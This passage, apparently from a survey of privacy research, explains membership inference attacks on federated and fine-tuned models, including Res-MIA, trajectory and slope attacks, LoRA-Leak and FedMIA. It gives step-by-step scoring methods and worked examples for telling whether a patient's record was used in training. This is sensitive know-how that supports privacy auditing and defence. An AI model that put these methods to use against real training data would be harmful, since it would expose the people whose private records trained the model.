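Unlike the other authors, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki attacked a federated model, and they trained no reference models. Their attack, Res-MIA, is based on the idea that a model relies on fine detail to recognise its training pictures and on coarse shapes and colours to recognise new ones. Removing the fine detail should therefore lower the model's confidence more on members than on non-members.

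The attacker halves the picture's resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, enlarges it to its original size by repeating pixels, and queries the model again. Five halvings take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels down to an effective resolution of one pixel. If *c₀* is the model's confidence in its first answer and *c_K* its confidence in that same answer after *K* steps, the score is

$$S = \frac{c_0 - c_K}{K}$$

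A larger drop counts as evidence of membership. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki describe the score as a rate of decline over successive steps, but the intermediate confidences cancel out of the sum, so the score depends only on the original picture and the last one, which is a single flat colour.

Ten clients held equal shares of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and together trained an image network, ResNet-18, until it classified about 85% of new pictures correctly. The test used 1,000 members, 100 from each client, and 1,000 non-members. Res-MIA reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than the loss attack. An attack using entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes, reached only 0.68. When set to find 80% of the members, the loss attack wrongly flagged 38% of the non-members, twice as many as Res-MIA. Res-MIA's AUC ranged only from 0.86 to 0.89 from client to client,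 so no client was much safer than the others. The clients held similar data, though, and the risk might vary more between hospitals with different patients.

This is good evidence that averaging over ten clients doesn't make a finished model safe, but weaker evidence about the method. The target's accuracy was well below the 94% that Jebreel and Sánchez got from the same type of network, and a model that generalizes badly is easier to attack. The result also depends on how the attacker enlarges the picture. With smooth interpolation instead of repeated pixels, the AUC was 0.72, below that of the loss. Finally, 1,000 non-members are too few to measure performance precisely at very low false-positive rates.

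### Making a history by copying the model

A server can track a record's loss from round to round, but an outsider can measure only the final value. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) substitute for the missing values by training a copy of the finished model and saving versions of the copy during training.

In this technique, called distillation, the attacker queries the finished model about a large set of other pictures and trains a new model to reproduce its answers, saving a checkpoint after each pass over the pictures. The attacker then computes the target record's loss on every checkpoint and on the finished model, and this list of losses is the record's trajectory. To learn what members' trajectories look like, the attacker trains one shadow model on similar data, distils it in the same way, and trains a classifier on the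 trajectories of the shadow model's known members and non-members.

The trajectory helps separate records that end up with the same low loss. Liu and colleagues found that non-members with a low loss tend to be easy pictures, which a model classifies correctly early in training, whereas many members reach a low loss only gradually. On CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, their attack found 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 5.0% but needed 256 reference models. The best of the other attacks limited to a single reference model found 0.6%. The target model was badly overfitted, with an accuracy of 97.4% on training pictures and 60.7% on new ones, so these shares would probably be lower for a better model. Liu and colleagues' attack also used 220,000 pictures for copying, and with 20,000 it found only 1.8% of members.

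The copy's training history differs from the original's. The copy never trains on the target record and learns about it only from the finished model's outputs. By the inequality in the previous section, processing an observation can't add evidence to it, so distillation can only reveal traces that later rounds haven't erased from the finished model.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base

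An outsider sometimes has slightly more than the finished model. Many developers fine-tune a public language model on private text. If a group of hospitals does this by federated training, the starting model *w₀* is available to anyone, so an outsider has both the first and last models of the run. The base model also serves as a ready-made reference model, because its loss on a record shows how hard the record was before the private training began.

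Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested this idea on models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that leaves the base weights *W* fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Because LoRA trains so few numbers, some researchers had concluded that it leaked little. Ran and colleagues' framework contains fifteen attacks, five of them new versions that subtract what the base model gives. Applied to the loss, the subtraction is

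$$\text{score}(x) = \ell(x;\, \text{base}) - \ell(x;\, \text{tuned})$$

so a large drop during fine-tuning points to membership. The other versions do the same with different signals.

Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, on 8,000 medical exam questions for three passes. The best attack had an AUC of 0.775 with the base model as a reference and 0.689 without it. That attack looks at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model found least likely, and measures how far each one's log-probability lies from the average over all the tokens that could have come next. On the same questions, using the base model barely improved the plain loss attack, from 0.600 to 0.609. They also tried reference models fine-tuned on similar news text, but the unmodified base model generally worked better. They report only AUC, on 512 members and 512 non-members,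 so their results don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured this with an attack that requires no training and runs each of the two models once per text. It uses only the positions where the tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. A training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 when *p* is 0.95 and 0.90 when *p* is 0.10, so training on a text leaves its clearest trace where the model was predicting badly.

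At each of these positions, the attacker computes how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at five positions are +0.9, +0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4. Fine-tuning on related text also raises some probabilities for non-members, but less consistently.

On encyclopedia text, with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, the attack found 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, against 1.8% for the best earlier attack. The way the developer had fine-tuned the model made an enormous difference. On a set of news articles, Ilić and colleagues got these results at the same false-positive rate:

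| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 33.1% of members found | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

LoRA protects members, as the earlier researchers thought, but the protection is incomplete and seems to weaken as models grow. When all the weights of the larger models were trained, an outsider with two public files could identify nearly every article in the private training set. Ilić and colleagues trained each model centrally on 10,000 texts, and the attack weakened as they increased the number towards 250,000. A federation with many clients would often train on a number of texts near the top of that range or above it.

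The comparison assumes that the base model had not already trained on the record's text. If it had, its loss on that text would start low and fall less during fine-tuning.

### What the outsider still lacks

A successful attack on the finished model usually shows only whether a record was somewhere in the federation's data. The finished model is an average across clients, so it seldom shows which client held the record, though the server can investigate this from the clients' separate uploads. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki could compute an AUC for each client only because they had assigned the pictures to clients themselves.

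The outsider also can't tell when the record was used. Two federations might produce very similar final models even if one trained on a patient's file in round 3 and the other in round 300. Comparing snapshots from rounds 2 and 3 would distinguish the two cases.

Traces can also disappear before training ends. In the earlier example with three clients and one parameter, the gap between the two possible worlds had almost vanished by the end of training. Real networks can retain traces of unusual records for much longer. But a phone that takes part once, early in a run of thousands of rounds, may leave very little trace in the released model, even if its trace was clear at the time.

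### How averaging weakens the signal

Consider first a round in which each client takes a single gradient step on all its data. If client *k* holds *n_k* records, each record supplies 1/*n_k* of that client's gradient. The server then multiplies the client's change by *n_k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of records in the whole round, so each record ends up with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{n_k} \cdot \frac{n_k}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$$

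Training on pooled data would give a record the same weight. A patient's record at a small hospital counts as much as one at a large hospital, and adding clients reduces each record's influence only because it adds data.

Clients usually take many steps, however, and their models drift towards their own records before the server averages them. Suppose there are ten equal clients, and training on one patient's file raises a parameter of that client's model by 0.02. The average rises by 0.002. Random variation between training runs also shrinks, but more slowly. If it has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each client's model and is independent across clients, its standard deviation in the average is 0.02/√10, or about 0.0063. The patient's effect therefore falls from 1 standard deviation in the client's upload to 0.32 in the global model. With *K* equal clients, it falls to 1/√*K* standard deviations.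 If the patient is as likely to be a member as not, the best test on this parameter is right 69% of the time on the upload, 56% on the average of ten clients and 52% on the average of a hundred.

Experiments support this. Nasr and colleagues' client attack, which works from the averaged models, lost much of its accuracy when the number of participants rose from two to five. For finished models the evidence is less direct and comes from pooled training. When Liu and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 25,000 pictures, the share of members their attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 5.3% to 2.1%, though it rose to 2.8% at 30,000.

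The calculation for one parameter understates the risk, because a real model has millions of parameters and a record may be used in hundreds of rounds. An attack can add up many faint effects, which is presumably how Res-MIA could still distinguish members after averaging over ten clients. Dilution also gives the least protection to a small group of organisations that each train for many rounds on the same few patients.

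## What a sequence of saved models adds

Anyone who saves the global model after every round can test a record on each copy. The results form the record's real trajectory across rounds, which an outsider can only imitate by distilling the finished model. Bai and colleagues call attacks that use trajectories "trend-based". The experiments in *United We Defend* (2026) include seven such attacks, some suited to what the server can see and others to what a client can see.

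### Signals that a single model cannot show

Suppose a federation of hospitals trains a model for 50 rounds and one client saves the global model every tenth round. The table shows the probability that each saved model assigns to the correct diagnosis for four invented X-rays.

| X-ray | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unusual, member | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
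| B: easy, non-member | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| C: rare, member used only in round 15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| D: rare, non-member | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A and B both end at 0.95, so an outsider who queries the finished model gets the same answer for each. The earlier saved models show that B scored high from the start, while A rose only gradually. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their distilled copies.

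The timing of a rise in confidence can also suggest which participant held a record. If the model's confidence in a record jumps in exactly the rounds that one hospital joined, the record probably came from that hospital.

C's hospital trained once, in round 15. The model's confidence on C rose to 0.40 and then sank as later rounds trained the model on other people's X-rays, until C looked just like D. Researchers call this forgetting, and the earlier example with three clients and one parameter was an extreme case of it. When a model forgets a record, the best evidence of membership is in a snapshot from soon after the record was used, and an outsider never sees that snapshot.

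### How weak evidence adds up

A long history can also help when no single snapshot is very informative. Suppose that in any one snapshot, members score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average, and that both groups' scores follow a normal distribution. The AUC is then 0.56, barely better than guessing. An attacker with *T* snapshots can average the scores. If each snapshot separates the groups by *d*, and the scores from any two snapshots have a correlation of ρ within each group, the average separates the groups by

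$$d_T = d\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}}$$

| | Separation | AUC | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 snapshot | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| 100 independent snapshots | 2.00 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 100 snapshots with correlation 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.25% |

A hundred independent snapshots turn a nearly useless attack into a strong one. If the snapshots have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred of them help the attack only about as much as two independent ones, and even a million would not raise the separation above 0.283.

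Scores from real snapshots are correlated, because each model starts from the previous one and an easy X-ray gets a high score from all of them. But an attacker can exploit this correlation by subtracting one snapshot's score from another's. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and the attacker has an early snapshot from before the model memorized anything (separation 0) and a late one (separation 0.2). The difference between the two scores still separates the groups by 0.2, but its standard deviation is only √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45, because most of the effect of the record's difficulty cancels out. The separation is therefore 0.45 standard deviations, and the AUC is 0.62. Averaging a hundred late snapshots with the same correlation would give a separation of only 0.21.

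So the number of snapshots matters less than how different they are and how the attacker combines them. (Differential privacy, by contrast, has to assume the best possible combination, which is why its guarantees weaken as the rounds add up.)

### A classifier trained on five snapshots

Nasr and colleagues left the combining to a neural network. Their attack on a federation works like this:

1. For each saved model, the attacker runs the record through it and notes the output of each layer, the final prediction and the loss.
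2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss on that record for the parameters of each layer.
3. The attacker stacks each kind of measurement across the saved models, so that the five losses from five snapshots, for example, form one list.
4. A small network processes each stack, and another network combines the results into one membership score.
5. The attacker trains all these networks together on records whose membership is already known.

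The attack uses gradients because training pushes the gradient on each training record towards zero. A model may classify a new record correctly and still have a larger gradient on it than on a member. Against a finished DenseNet image network that classified 82% of new pictures correctly, the attack was right 67.7% of the time using the layers' outputs and 74.3% of the time using gradients.

The federation had four participants, and each trained for one epoch (one pass over its data) per round. Limited computing power restricted the attack to five saved epochs. The attacker also needed a lot of prior knowledge. On CIFAR-100, each participant trained on 30,000 pictures, and the attacker already knew 15,000 members and 5,000 non-members. On the Texas hospital records and the Purchase100 shopping records, the number of members the attacker knew was also half the number of records each participant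 had.

The choice of epochs strongly affects the server's accuracy, as the earlier comparison of early and late snapshots showed. Against AlexNet, an older image network, accuracy was 79.5% with epochs 50 to 250 and 85.1% with epochs 100 to 300. The two sets differ by only one snapshot, with epoch 300 replacing epoch 50.

### Server, client and outsider compared

Nasr and colleagues also used the weights of finished, centrally trained models to attack them. The table compares this attack with the passive attacks on the federation. All figures are attack accuracies on equal numbers of members and non-members.

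| Data and model | Finished model | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 75.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 74.3% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Texas hospital records | 68.3% | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The client did worse than the attacker with only a finished model in all four rows, and the server did worse in two. The attackers faced different models, so the comparison doesn't show that saved snapshots are of little use to a client.

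The finished Texas model was trained on 10,000 records, while the four participants trained on 8,000 each, or 32,000 in all. For Purchase100, the finished model was trained on 20,000 records and the participants on 40,000 in all. A model with more training data usually memorizes each record less. For CIFAR-100, the finished models came from a public repository and were trained on 50,000 pictures. The dataset has only 60,000 pictures, so the participants' shares overlapped and many pictures belonged to several participants. Those pictures probably left a stronger trace in the averaged model than a hospital's unique patients would.

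The attackers' side knowledge also differed. Against the finished CIFAR-100 models, the attacker had 25,000 known members to learn from instead of 15,000. Raising the number of known members from 10,000 to 25,000, with more known non-members too, improved the attack on the finished AlexNet from 73.2% to 75.1%. The server trails on Texas and Purchase100 by no more than that 1.9-point gain.

The client figure for AlexNet is also uncertain. It is 73.1% in the main comparison and 76.7% in a second table that varies the number of participants, though both figures are for a federation of four. If 76.7% is right, the client beat the finished-model attacker on AlexNet.

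A fair test of what earlier snapshots add would attack the finished federated model alone, then repeat the attack with the snapshots included. Nasr and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a model on 60% of the data, fine-tuned it on the other 40%, and gave the attacker the versions from before and after fine-tuning.

| Data and model | Original data vs non-members | New data vs non-members | Original vs new data |
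|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 75.4% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 74.6% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 68.4% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Purchase100 | 73.8% | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The accuracies in the first column are within half a point of those for a single finished model, so the second version hardly helped the attacker tell members from non-members. It did give the attacker some ability to tell when a member entered the data. The updates that Jagielski and colleagues attacked leaked far more about the new records. One likely reason is that the "new" data in Nasr and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test were 20,000 pictures, so each one had little influence on the change between the two models.

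### One number per snapshot

An attacker who follows Nasr and colleagues must compute a separate gradient for every record at each AlexNet snapshot, which takes a lot of computation and storage. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, used only the probability that each snapshot gives to a record's correct label, so five snapshots produce five numbers per record. They passed this series to a small network designed for time series, trained on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. Their attacker watches the models that one client uploads, so it could be the server or an eavesdropper.

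They tested it on the same kind of federation, with four clients. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, it was more accurate than the larger attack for every choice of snapshots:

| Epochs observed | Zari and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5th, up to epoch 25 | 64.0% | 57.4% |
| Every 10th, up to epoch 50 | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| Every 50th, from epoch 50 to 250 | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Every 50th, from epoch 100 to 300 | 89.5% | 85.1% |

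The attack network used about 1 MB of memory instead of about 1 GB, and 6,660 arithmetic operations instead of 1.44 billion. The right-hand column's figures match the published ones to the decimal, so the two attacks probably ran against separately trained models, which may explain some of the gap.

The shortcut failed on Purchase100, a set of shopping records. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 72.4% for the attack with gradients, and using 30 snapshots instead of five raised it only to 62.3%. On this dataset, the gradients apparently contained evidence of membership that the model's confidence did not.

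Zari and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the spacing of snapshots matters. In a separate test on AlexNet, an attack using the last ten epochs reached 87.9% accuracy, 1.6 points less than one using five snapshots spread over 200 epochs. The calculation with correlated snapshots would predict this, because consecutive models near the end of training are almost identical, but such a small gap could have other causes. When the attacker didn't know the record's label and used the entropy of the prediction instead, accuracy with the last ten epochs fell to 78.6%.

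### The slope of a trajectory

Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, needed no attack network at all. They designed their method for a hospital or other client that wants to check its own exposure during training, and they noticed that the model's confidence climbs faster on members than on non-members. So they fit a straight line to the trajectory and use its slope as the membership score. If *c_u* is the model's confidence in the correct label at round *u*, the slope after *t* rounds is

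$$b_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} w_u\, c_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{6\,(2u - t - 1)}{t\,(t^2 - 1)}$$

This is the ordinary least-squares slope. (The weight printed in the paper is slightly different and would give a positive slope to a record whose confidence never changed.) With five snapshots, the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Early values count negatively and late ones positively, so a record that was easy all along scores close to zero. For the four X-rays, the slopes are:

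- A (unusual, member): 0.225
- B (easy, non-member): 0.024
- C (rare, member used only in round 15): −0.021
- D (rare, non-member): 0.005

The slope identifies A as a member and B as a non-member, which an attack on the finished model could not do. But it ranks C, the forgotten member, below both non-members. To detect C, an attacker would have to look for a sudden jump between neighbouring snapshots, as one of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks does.

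Chang and colleagues compared these methods on the same federated models, so their experiment isolates what the history adds better than Nasr and colleagues' does. Four clients with 4,500 pictures each trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 200 rounds, and the attacker saw one client's uploads. In the table, the loss methods classify a record as a member if its loss is low or has dropped a lot.

| Score | Models used | AUC | Members found at 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR |
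|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the last model | 1 | 0.903 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Average loss | All | 0.901 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Loss on first model minus loss on last | 2 | 0.879 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Largest drop in loss in one round | All | 0.200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slope of the loss | All | 0.950 | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Slope of the confidence | All | 0.975 | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| LiRA with 16 reference models | 1 | 0.882 | 3.1% | 15.2% |
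| Slope with 16 reference models | All | 0.983 | 32.4% | 62.6% |

Averaging the loss over 200 rounds was no better than using the last model alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the slope of the confidence found more than ten times as many members as the last model's loss. This fits the earlier calculation, in which averaging keeps each record's difficulty and subtraction removes it. Subtracting the last loss from the first did not help, presumably because the first model is untrained and its loss reflects little about a record's difficulty. The largest one-round drop was worse than guessing because non-members had bigger drops, perhaps because their losses are high and vary more from round to round. Every record in this federation took part in every round, so that method had no one-off jumps like C's to find.

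The last row combines the slope with LiRA. The attacker trains the reference models alongside the federation and compares slopes instead of single confidences. A client's data rarely resembles the other clients' data, so Chang and colleagues also trained the reference models to imitate the target model's outputs.

Computing the slope also took only about 1.2 seconds per round, compared with 2.3 seconds for the training itself and about 860 seconds for methods that need a gradient for each record.

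These results came from a badly overfitted model, which classified every training picture correctly but only 34% of new ones. On CIFAR-10, where the model got 72% of new pictures right, the confidence slope found 3.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for LiRA. On the other datasets, Chang and colleagues measured how many members they found at a false-positive rate of 2%, where guessing would find 2%. The slope found 34% for the Texas records, whose model was right 43% of the time on new patients. A longer history helps an attacker very little when the model has memorized almost nothing. The slope found only 2.4% of members for kidney scans and 1.9% for a simple set of medical images, whose models were right 96% and 100% of the time.

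More snapshots don't make up for a lack of memorization either. Chang and colleagues also tested federated learning with each client sending a single gradient per round. After 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, the confidence-slope attack on the global models identified 0.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.6% after 100 rounds of ordinary federated averaging.

These last two figures use only the global models, which every client sees. On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the confidence slope found 15.2% of members from the global models and 12.8% from a client's uploads. At 0.5%, it found more from the uploads, 43.2% against 27.2%. Chang and colleagues suspect that averaging makes the global model's trajectory smoother and the slope easier to measure. With four clients, averaging does not protect members much from a client that saves the global model every round.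 Protection improved with more clients. When Chang and colleagues gave each client 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the slope found 52% of members with ten clients and 23% with a hundred, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

### One round against many

In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six existing attacks, three that use a single training round and three that use many. They then tested their own attack, which also draws on the other clients' uploads. Ten clients trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds, with 5,000 pictures each.

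Several of these attacks use the direction of a client's update. If a client trained on a record, its update should point partly in the direction that reduces the loss on that record. The cosine similarity between these two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In a large network, the gradients of different records are nearly unrelated, so even a small positive cosine is evidence of membership. A related attack, the gradient difference, checks whether removing the record's gradient from the update makes the update shorter.

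The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last two columns are for an image-generating diffusion model.

| Attack | Rounds used | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Diffusion, CIFAR-100 | Diffusion, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | One | 0.18% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Gradient size | One | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Gradient cosine | One | 7.26% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Loss series | Many | 25.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
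| Average gradient cosine | Many | 54.66% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gradient difference | Many | 20.52% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

For AlexNet, the gain from using many rounds looks huge, but averaging the cosine raised the AUC only from 0.78 to 0.85. If the scores were normally distributed, averaging 300 snapshots whose scores had a correlation of about 0.55 with one another would produce that improvement. Under the same assumption, however, the attack would find only about 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it actually found about ten times that share. Averaging over rounds evidently helped much more with the most exposed records than with typical ones, which an AUC can't show.

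It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the history, because the paper does not specify which round the one-round attacks used, or whether the loss attack ran on the global model or on the client's upload. Both choices could matter a lot. If the attacks used the last round, the model had already fitted its training pictures, and their gradients had shrunk so much that the cosine would be mostly noise. A round from the middle of training might have worked better.

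The choice of non-members makes the question about the model more important. Zhu and colleagues wanted to tell whether a picture belonged to one particular client, so they drew non-members from a tenth of the test set and a tenth of each other client's training data. By those proportions, about four in five "non-members" had been used to train the global model. A loss attack on the global model could hardly have separated those pictures from the target client's, however much the model leaked. The jump from 0.18% to 25.3% may therefore reflect a change of model as well as a change from one round to many.

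For the diffusion model, a history of snapshots made little difference. Averaging the cosine lowered the share of members found on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 2.4% to 1.8%. On CIFAR-100 it raised the share from 1.2% to 1.8% but lowered the AUC from 0.61 to 0.59. Every baseline was weak there, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61. This federation ran for only 20 rounds, and clients uploaded embeddings (short lists of numbers that steer the image generator) instead of whole models, so the attacker had fewer snapshots with less information in each.

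Even with AlexNet, the success of the average-cosine attack levelled off around round 200 and then dipped slightly. An optimal test can never do worse with more snapshots, so the dip comes from giving every round equal weight, which lets the uninformative late gradients dilute the useful ones. The slope attack, by contrast, kept finding more members in Chang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

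### When a record becomes exposed

Early snapshots and late gradients both give weak evidence of membership, which raises the question of when a record's membership becomes visible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, followed individual records through 400 epochs of training on pooled data, saving a checkpoint every ten epochs and attacking each one with LiRA. They repeated this over many models, some trained with a given picture and some without, to compute a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for that picture. The picture's exposure at any epoch is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

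Most pictures in a simple dataset of handwritten digits had near-zero exposure throughout. On harder datasets, the pictures split into a safe group and an exposed one. On CIFAR-10, at the peak, about 13% of the safe pictures became highly exposed between one measurement and the next. The pictures that ended up exposed were mostly those that were hard for the model to learn.

Chen and colleagues then asked how early they could predict which pictures would be exposed in the finished model. They added up how much each picture's exposure had changed so far and flagged the pictures with the largest totals. By epoch 150, this identified more than 70% of the pictures that would be exposed at the end. Nasr and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their attack improved most between the first 25 epochs and the first 50. A hospital that leaves a federation well before the end may therefore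 already have enough snapshots to threaten the patients at greatest risk. However, Chen and colleagues' procedure is a research measurement that requires far more training runs than most attackers could carry out.

They describe exposure that builds up as a model trains on the same records repeatedly. This also happened in the federated experiments by Nasr, Zari, Chang and Zhu and their colleagues, where every client trained in every round. None of them tested a record like C, which a client uses once and the model then forgets. Such records would be normal in a federation of phones. Saved snapshots might help an attacker most there, because the finished model would have lost most of the evidence, but the slope would be a poor way to find that evidence.

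## What the server learns from separate client updates

A server without secure aggregation receives a separate upload from each client in every round. Each upload is roughly the sum of the gradients of that client's own records, and it mixes far fewer records than the global model does.

### Comparing an update with one record's gradient

Write client *k*'s update as the model it started from minus the model it sent back. Each local step subtracts a small multiple of a batch gradient, so the update is that multiple times the sum of all the batch gradients. If the model moves little during local training, then

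$$u_k = w_t - w_{t+1}^k \approx c \sum_{z \in D_k} \nabla \ell(w_t; z)$$

where *D_k* is the client's data and *c* is a positive constant. The server has *w_t*, so it can compute the gradient *g* of any record it already holds and check whether *g* looks like one of the terms in the sum. The usual check is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u_k, g) = \frac{u_k \cdot g}{\lVert u_k \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

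Suppose a client holds three records, with gradients (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0). Its update is proportional to (1,1,1,0), which has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each record's gradient. A record whose gradient is (0,0,0,1) has a cosine similarity of 0 with the update.

In a network with millions of parameters, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles, whereas a model with four parameters has room for only four gradients at right angles to one another. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) observed in *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* that the gradients of large image classifiers behave much like independent random directions once the model generalizes well. Their attacker watches the traffic between the server and one client and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, needs no private training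 data.

If gradients were independent random directions of equal length, a member's gradient would have a cosine of about 1/√*n* with the update from a client holding *n* records, and a non-member's would have a cosine of about 0. For a model with *d* parameters, both values would have a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, separating the two groups by √(*d*/*n*) standard deviations. With 5,000 records and a million parameters, the member cosine would be 0.014 and the standard deviation 0.001, a separation of 14 standard deviations. Averaging the updates of ten such clients would combine 50,000 records and reduce the separation to 4.5 standard deviations. By this formula, larger models should also leak more, and Li and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger when they enlarged a network without changing its design.

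A separation of 14 standard deviations would expose every member, but real gradients are much less cleanly separated. The one-round cosine attack that Zhu and colleagues tested on AlexNet found 7.26% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Images of the same class push the model in similar directions, and the model changes during local training. Some records therefore have gradients that align with nearly every client's update, so a high cosine may show only that the record is typical.

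### FedMIA: the other clients as a comparison group

LiRA deals with typical records by training reference models without the record in question. A server already has something similar, because every client in a round starts from the same global model and trains the same network. If no two clients hold the same record, then all but one of the uploads at most come from clients that never saw it. FedMIA uses them like this:

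1. For each client, the server computes the cosine between its update and the record's gradient on the global model.
2. It sets aside the target client and takes the mean and standard deviation of the other cosines. It discards any that lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, since that client may have trained on the record.
3. It recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the cosines that remain and treats them as a normal distribution. The target's score for the round is Φ((M − μ)/σ), where M is the target's cosine and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.
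4. It averages the scores over all rounds and labels the record a member if the average exceeds a threshold.

The test is one-sided, measuring only how unusually high the cosine would be for a non-member. Computing LiRA's full likelihood ratio would also require the distribution of updates that used the record, and the server can't sample those updates.

Here is one round with invented numbers. Ten hospitals take part, and the server wants to know about hospital A.

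| Record | A's cosine | Mean of the other nine | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare case in A's data | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Typical case in nobody's data | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Rare case in B's data | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

For A's rare case, the cosines with the other nine clients' updates are 0.007, 0.008, 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.012 and 0.013. The cosine with A's update is two standard deviations above their mean. The typical case has a cosine twice as high, but it has that same cosine with every client's update, so comparing across clients correctly gives it a low score.

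In the last row, the other cosines are the same except for that of B, which trained on the record and has 0.028 instead of 0.010. This raises the mean to 0.012 and triples the standard deviation, so the cutoff in step 2 is 0.012 + 3 × 0.006 = 0.030 and the rule keeps B. Among nine values, none can lie more than √8, or about 2.83, standard deviations above the mean, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. With ten clients, as in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, the published rule can therefore never discard anything, and it needs at least twelve clients to do so.

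The failure does no harm here, since B's high cosine only makes A look less likely to hold the record. It would matter if A and B held the same scan. With a cosine of 0.014, A would then score 0.63, compared with 0.97 if the server left B out. Zhu and colleagues assume that the clients' data never overlap, which is true when researchers split up a benchmark but not always when hospitals refer patients to each other.

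A single score of 0.98 is weak evidence of membership, because about one non-member in 43 would score at least as high. Averaging over rounds strengthens it. If a non-member's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its average over 300 independent rounds will almost always lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A member whose cosine is typically half a standard deviation above the non-member average will average about 0.64. The rounds are not independent, though, since each client trains on the same data every time. If A treats many patients like the one in question, its cosine will be a little high in every round, and averaging will not remove that bias.

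Zhu and colleagues also ran FedMIA using the loss instead of the cosine. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alongside the result of the best of the six earlier attacks on each task. DermNet is a collection of photographs of skin diseases.

| Model and data | Best earlier attack | FedMIA, loss | FedMIA, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.66% | 53.78% | 66.98% |
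| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 44.02% | 57.36% | 68.74% |
| AlexNet, DermNet | 41% | 48.23% | 62.27% |
| ResNet18, DermNet | 32.2% | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Diffusion, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the server can identify about two thirds of a client's pictures while wrongly flagging one picture in a thousand. Adding the comparison with other clients to the average cosine improves the attack considerably on all four classification tasks. For ResNet18 on the skin photographs, the comparison raises the share of pictures found from 19.93% to 31.8%. The best earlier attack in that setting was the loss series.

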